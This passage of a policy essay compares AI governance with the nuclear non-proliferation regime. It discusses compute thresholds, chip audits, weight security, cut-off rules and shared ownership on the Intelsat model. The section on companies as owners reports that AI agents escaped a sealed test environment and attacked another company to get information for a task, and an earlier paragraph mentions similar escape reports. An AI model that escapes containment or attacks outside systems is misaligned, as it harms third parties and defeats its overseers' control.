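Physics fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, but the computing needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve, so this threshold would go out of date. Suppose the computing needed falls to a third each year, which is close to what Epoch AI has estimated for language models. The run that took 29,000 chips would take about 9,700 a year later, 1,070 after three years and 360 after four. By then it would fit within the roughly 750 chips that a Chinese company may rent under the American rule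 of November 2026. A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but each reduction would cover more companies and more harmless work. Belfield concedes that his scheme would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or companies learned to spread training across many small sites.

Tests of ability avoid this problem. In a series of articles on Atoms for Peace and AI, Hatz and a co-author recommend "if-then commitments". Developers could continue their work until a test showed an ability that everyone had agreed in advance was dangerous, such as the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon. They would then have to take measures that were also agreed in advance. Countries would not have to accept a permanent ban on building anything, and the rule would apply to the leader too.

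A test can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not identify the dangerous users. Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find weak points in software, which is why Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to chosen partners. A supplier can screen users only while it hosts the model. Hatz and her co-author also acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably verify that an advanced model is safe, so a developer might pass a test and still release a harmful model.

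### Copies and imitations

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that test, but the commentary argues that chips don't, because smugglers have taken large numbers to China and Chinese companies will eventually learn to make their own.

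The commentary also points out that even a crude atomic bomb changes a country's position completely, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. An open model some months behind is good enough for most businesses and for many military tasks, such as predicting when equipment will fail, so a supplier that withholds its best model may be withholding very little.

According to Belfield, each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. On this evidence, chips are easier to control than centrifuge parts, at least for some years. Pakistan bought such parts from European companies even though their governments controlled exports of whole centrifuges.

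That is a good argument about who can train a model, but it applies much less to containing one that already exists. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive and could be sent over a gigabit office connection in a little over two hours. Pakistan needed about ten years to get from stolen centrifuge designs to highly enriched uranium in quantity, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run it on rented chips the same day. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues accept, in one of the main studies in favour of controlling computing, that the release of weights has no nuclear parallel.

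Defenders of the nuclear comparison can answer that controls never had to be perfect. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that the number of nuclear powers has stayed at nine mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb and decided against it. The controls only had to make getting one harder for the few that wanted it.

This helps less with AI than it first appears to, because nearly every government wants AI. But using someone else's frontier model is different from having one's own. Belfield expected training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, more than almost any company and most states could afford. If a reliable foreign model is available, many governments will probably decide that a national one is not worth building, and the controls would need to deal only with the rest. This works only if buyers can rely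 on the seller, and American policy in June 2026 did not help to establish that they could.

### Inspecting a data centre

Verification is a dominant theme in the proposals for international institutions and agreements that Hatz reviews. Software is hard to verify because it changes quickly, emits no radiation and looks much the same whether its purpose is civil or military. Mauricio Baker, whom she cites, thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments began developing the methods early.

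In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded question to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method protects the company's secrets because it reveals nothing about the content of the work, but the auditor would need other tools to tell a secret training run from an ordinary customer's job.

Suppose that they could, and that an inspector could tell from a single chip whether it belonged to a hidden run. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and 29,000 of them are training a secret model, a random check of 20 chips would miss the run about once in a thousand attempts. If better methods have reduced the run to 1,070 chips, the same check would miss it four times in five, and the inspector would need to check about 280 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. That is still a modest number, so sample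 size would not be the obstacle at a site that inspectors know about.

Inspectors could still miss sites they don't know about, as they did in Iraq. A hidden data centre of 29,000 chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town, and its operator would have to buy the chips. Belfield's registry would therefore matter more than his audits. But chips are small, leave no traces of dust for inspectors to find, and have already reached banned buyers through several countries.

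Inspection also requires governments to reveal sensitive information. Concern about industrial secrets limited nuclear inspections in Japan and western Europe, and AI companies guard their training methods at least as closely. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust because each side exposed sensitive information.

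According to a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* (in Minval Politika's Russian translation), fear helped governments accept nuclear inspection. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and reports that models had escaped from their test environments are too remote from most people's lives to sustain public pressure for strict oversight. The article also warns against giving nuclear institutions too much credit. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan from getting the bomb, Israeli air strikes stopped Iraq and Syria, and the expense put off Sweden and Switzerland. Determined governments that could resist pressure, such as Pakistan and North Korea, got their bombs.

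The histories of South Korea and Taiwan support this, though the article slightly undervalues inspectors. American officials would have had a weaker case for applying pressure if the two governments had made no promises and there had been no inspectors to notice violations. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, conclude more practically that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. An agency can't certify national rules until governments have written them.

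### Companies as owners

Governments built nuclear weapons and still guard them, but companies own the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. President Eisenhower could offer uranium in 1953 because his government owned all of it, but a president could not offer Fable 5 in the same way because a company owns it.

Rebecca Gibbons, the political scientist who linked American nuclear help to support for the NPT, sees a deeper difference between nuclear weapons and AI. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she writes that states try to keep nuclear weapons in their own hands at all times, while AI companies earn money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. A few executives, whom voters did not choose and can't remove, decide when to release a model.

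She also describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. This matters for any plan to share AI while keeping control of its source, because OpenAI lost control of a model it had not shared with anyone.

O'Keefe sees private ownership as an advantage because a government can regulate its companies more readily than it can restrain its own army. He thinks his plan would work best if private firms did most of the development, but he worries that states will regulate their national champions too lightly or build frontier models themselves.

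American nuclear policy also relied on private companies, which sold the reactors once the two governments had signed an agreement. Companies could similarly sell access to hosted models under terms that governments had negotiated. The June order showed that Washington can stop a company within hours. Making a company keep supplying a customer it wants to drop would be harder, so a foreign government that wanted assurance would need promises from both the White House and the developer. The two do not always agree. Gibbons recalls that the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and that courts found the label unlawful.

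### A club and its lower ranks

Any group that gives some countries access to a technology and restricts others creates a hierarchy, and critics have made this complaint about the NPT since before the treaty existed. Hatz reports that several writers she reviews expect a club of AI powers to repeat the problem. She and her co-author add that withholding chips could deepen the division between blocs and provoke the arms race it was meant to prevent.

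An American rule of January 2025 showed what such a ranking might look like. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it sorted countries into a small group of close allies with almost no restrictions, a group under arms embargo that included China and Russia, and a large middle group. A country's place depended more on its relations with Washington than on what it had promised to do, so a government in the middle group had no clear way to move up. The Trump administration scrapped the rule but kept the power to decide country by country.

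The NPT is nevertheless evidence that countries will accept a lower status if they get something in return. Almost every state joined, including many that resented the privileges of the five nuclear powers. Members without nuclear weapons received a recognised right to peaceful technology and, often more important, their neighbours' promise not to acquire the weapons either. Belfield's treaty offers chips but is vaguer about what neighbouring countries would commit to. If Brazil adopted strict rules on AI, it would want to know that Argentina had done so too.

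Rivals are harder to persuade than clients. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both preferred that no other country acquire nuclear weapons. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. Amodei's coalition would seek a lead so large that rivals give in, the opposite of the superpowers' mutual vulnerability.

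China made recipients another offer in July 2025, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with technology sharing among its aims. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, regards it chiefly as a parallel institution meant to challenge British and American ones. That may be right about Beijing's motives, but a finance ministry in Africa or Central Asia is more likely to ask what it would receive. O'Keefe accepts that Western benefits would have to be ambitious to compete with Chinese help that has fewer conditions. He leaves open whether China should be a member, since its chip industry could seriously weaken the scheme if China stayed outside it.

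### What would make access acceptable

Recipients object to a supplier that can change the terms on its own, at any time and for reasons unrelated to the supply. They have rarely objected to dependence itself, and countries depend on each other for oil, aircraft and medicines. Three arrangements would reduce the risk of such changes.

A supplier's promise to deliver is weak by itself, as India found when the US Congress passed a law that overrode the fuel contract for Tarapur. The 2008 agreement between the two countries was stronger because India could build up a reserve of fuel. An equivalent for AI would be a sealed copy of the model, held in the recipient's country or by a neutral custodian, that could run if the supplier stopped the service for a reason the agreement did not allow. The recipient could use the copy but not extract the weights.

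The reserve would need chips to run the model as well as a copy of its weights. If 10 million people each made 20 requests a day, and each answer ran to 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce), they would use 200 billion tokens a day. A chip that produces 500 tokens a second makes about 43 million a day, so the country would need some 4,600 chips, and more at busy hours. The copy would also fall behind newer models, perhaps by a generation or two a year, though it would keep most services running while the government looked for another supplier. Engineers have not yet shown that they can stop a determined state from extracting the weights from a machine in its possession, so a supplier might agree to provide a sealed copy of a somewhat older model but not of its best.

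**Shared decisions on cut-offs.** O'Keefe expects members of his group to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". But a shared decision may take too long in an emergency, such as the discovery that a model will help anyone to attack a power grid. One compromise would let the supplier suspend access immediately but end the suspension after 14 days unless a panel of members confirmed it. Under that rule, the order of 12 June 2026 would have expired on 26 June unless other governments had been persuaded to confirm it. The panel would have reviewed Amazon's report and Anthropic's tests with no stake in defending the original decision.

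If the panel had to be unanimous to confirm a cut-off, a single ally of the offender could block it, as any of the five permanent members can in the Security Council. If the supplier could confirm it alone, the other members would have no say. Requiring the votes of the supplier and, say, a third of the other members would avoid both problems, though it would lead to some slow and political arguments.

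Washington would give up some freedom under such a rule and would want something in return. It has accepted similar limits before. In 1958 it let Euratom inspect its own members because Washington wanted a united western Europe, and fifty years later it promised to help India find other fuel suppliers in a crisis. In both cases it wanted the other side's cooperation for reasons that went well beyond nuclear energy.

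The nuclear agreements provided for inspecting only the recipient, but there are better reasons to inspect the supplier when the technology is AI. A foreign ministry that uses a hosted model sends it confidential material and has to trust its answers. The ministry can't see whether the developer has stored its questions, or whether somebody has altered the model to favour one side of a dispute. The recipient country is also exposed to accidents, because an agent that escapes in California can attack a computer in Nairobi.

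An international team could examine the developer's security, its handling of foreign data and its tests for dangerous abilities, and report to customers without publishing trade secrets. O'Keefe suggests that members assess one another, as governments already do over money laundering in the Financial Action Task Force. Recipients would accept inspections more readily if the supplier were inspected too, though he admits that governments may resist outside checks on models they build for their own security services.

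Under these arrangements, the recipient would still rely on foreign suppliers for the next model and most of its chips. But a government that could count on 14 days to contest a cutoff and a working copy of the model would have much less reason to spend billions on a national model than one that could lose all access by letter.

### Shared ownership: the example of Intelsat

The alternative to giving other countries better access is to give them part ownership. The United States did this with communications satellites in August 1964, when it and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat, which owned and ran a worldwide satellite network. Members paid for the satellites in proportion to their shares and divided the income. The American company Comsat held 61 percent, western Europe about 30.5, and Canada, Japan and Australia the remaining 8.5.

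Important decisions needed votes that exceeded the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points. The United States held 61 percent, so it needed partners to reach 73.5, while the others, with 39 percent between them, could decide nothing without it. Under permanent terms that took effect in 1973, shares followed each country's use of the network, and the American share had fallen to about a quarter by the 1980s.

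Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build such AI. It likes that Intelsat's founders started quickly on temporary terms that favoured the United States, then negotiated fairer ones once the network was working. The United States kept its lead in the early years, and its partners' stake in the common system made a competing one less appealing to them.

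A part-owner has much more secure access than a customer. No official could have cut West Germany off from Intelsat with a letter, as the Commerce Department did with foreign users of Fable 5. Intelsat's owners also shared its profits, which gave them a reason to want it to succeed that buyers of hosted access don't have. Of the AI proposals, Belfield's joint project between the United States and its allies comes closest to shared ownership, although he would combine it with strict controls on everyone else.

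Intelsat members who planned satellites of their own had to consult it first, but Indonesia, the Arab states and western Europe all went ahead with rival regional systems. A share in Intelsat's satellites also did not include the rockets to launch them. When France and West Germany built two experimental satellites called Symphonie in the early 1970s, the United States would launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened the case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in December 1979. Part-owners of an AI project would be in a similar position if the chips still came from a supplier that could refuse to provide them.

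The partners would also have to decide where to keep the weights. If the weights stayed in the United States, a future president could seize them, and the value of the partners' shares would depend on American courts. The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries to address the same danger, but each additional site holding the weights would be another place where they could be stolen. Engineers might divide the key that unlocks the model so that several members had to agree before anyone could run it. That would protect a minority partner better than a vote, but it would also let a few members switch the model off for everyone.

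Forethought's model, like Intelsat, suits countries that already trust one another. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) instead starts with rivals, proposing that Washington and Beijing jointly back the best AI laboratory in the world. If it worked, the laboratory would remove their main reason for racing. Klyman and Piliero cite a smaller precedent, in which the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each side was safer if the other had the locks, but a frontier model would also make its user stronger. Either government could also take what it had learned in the joint laboratory and continue alone.
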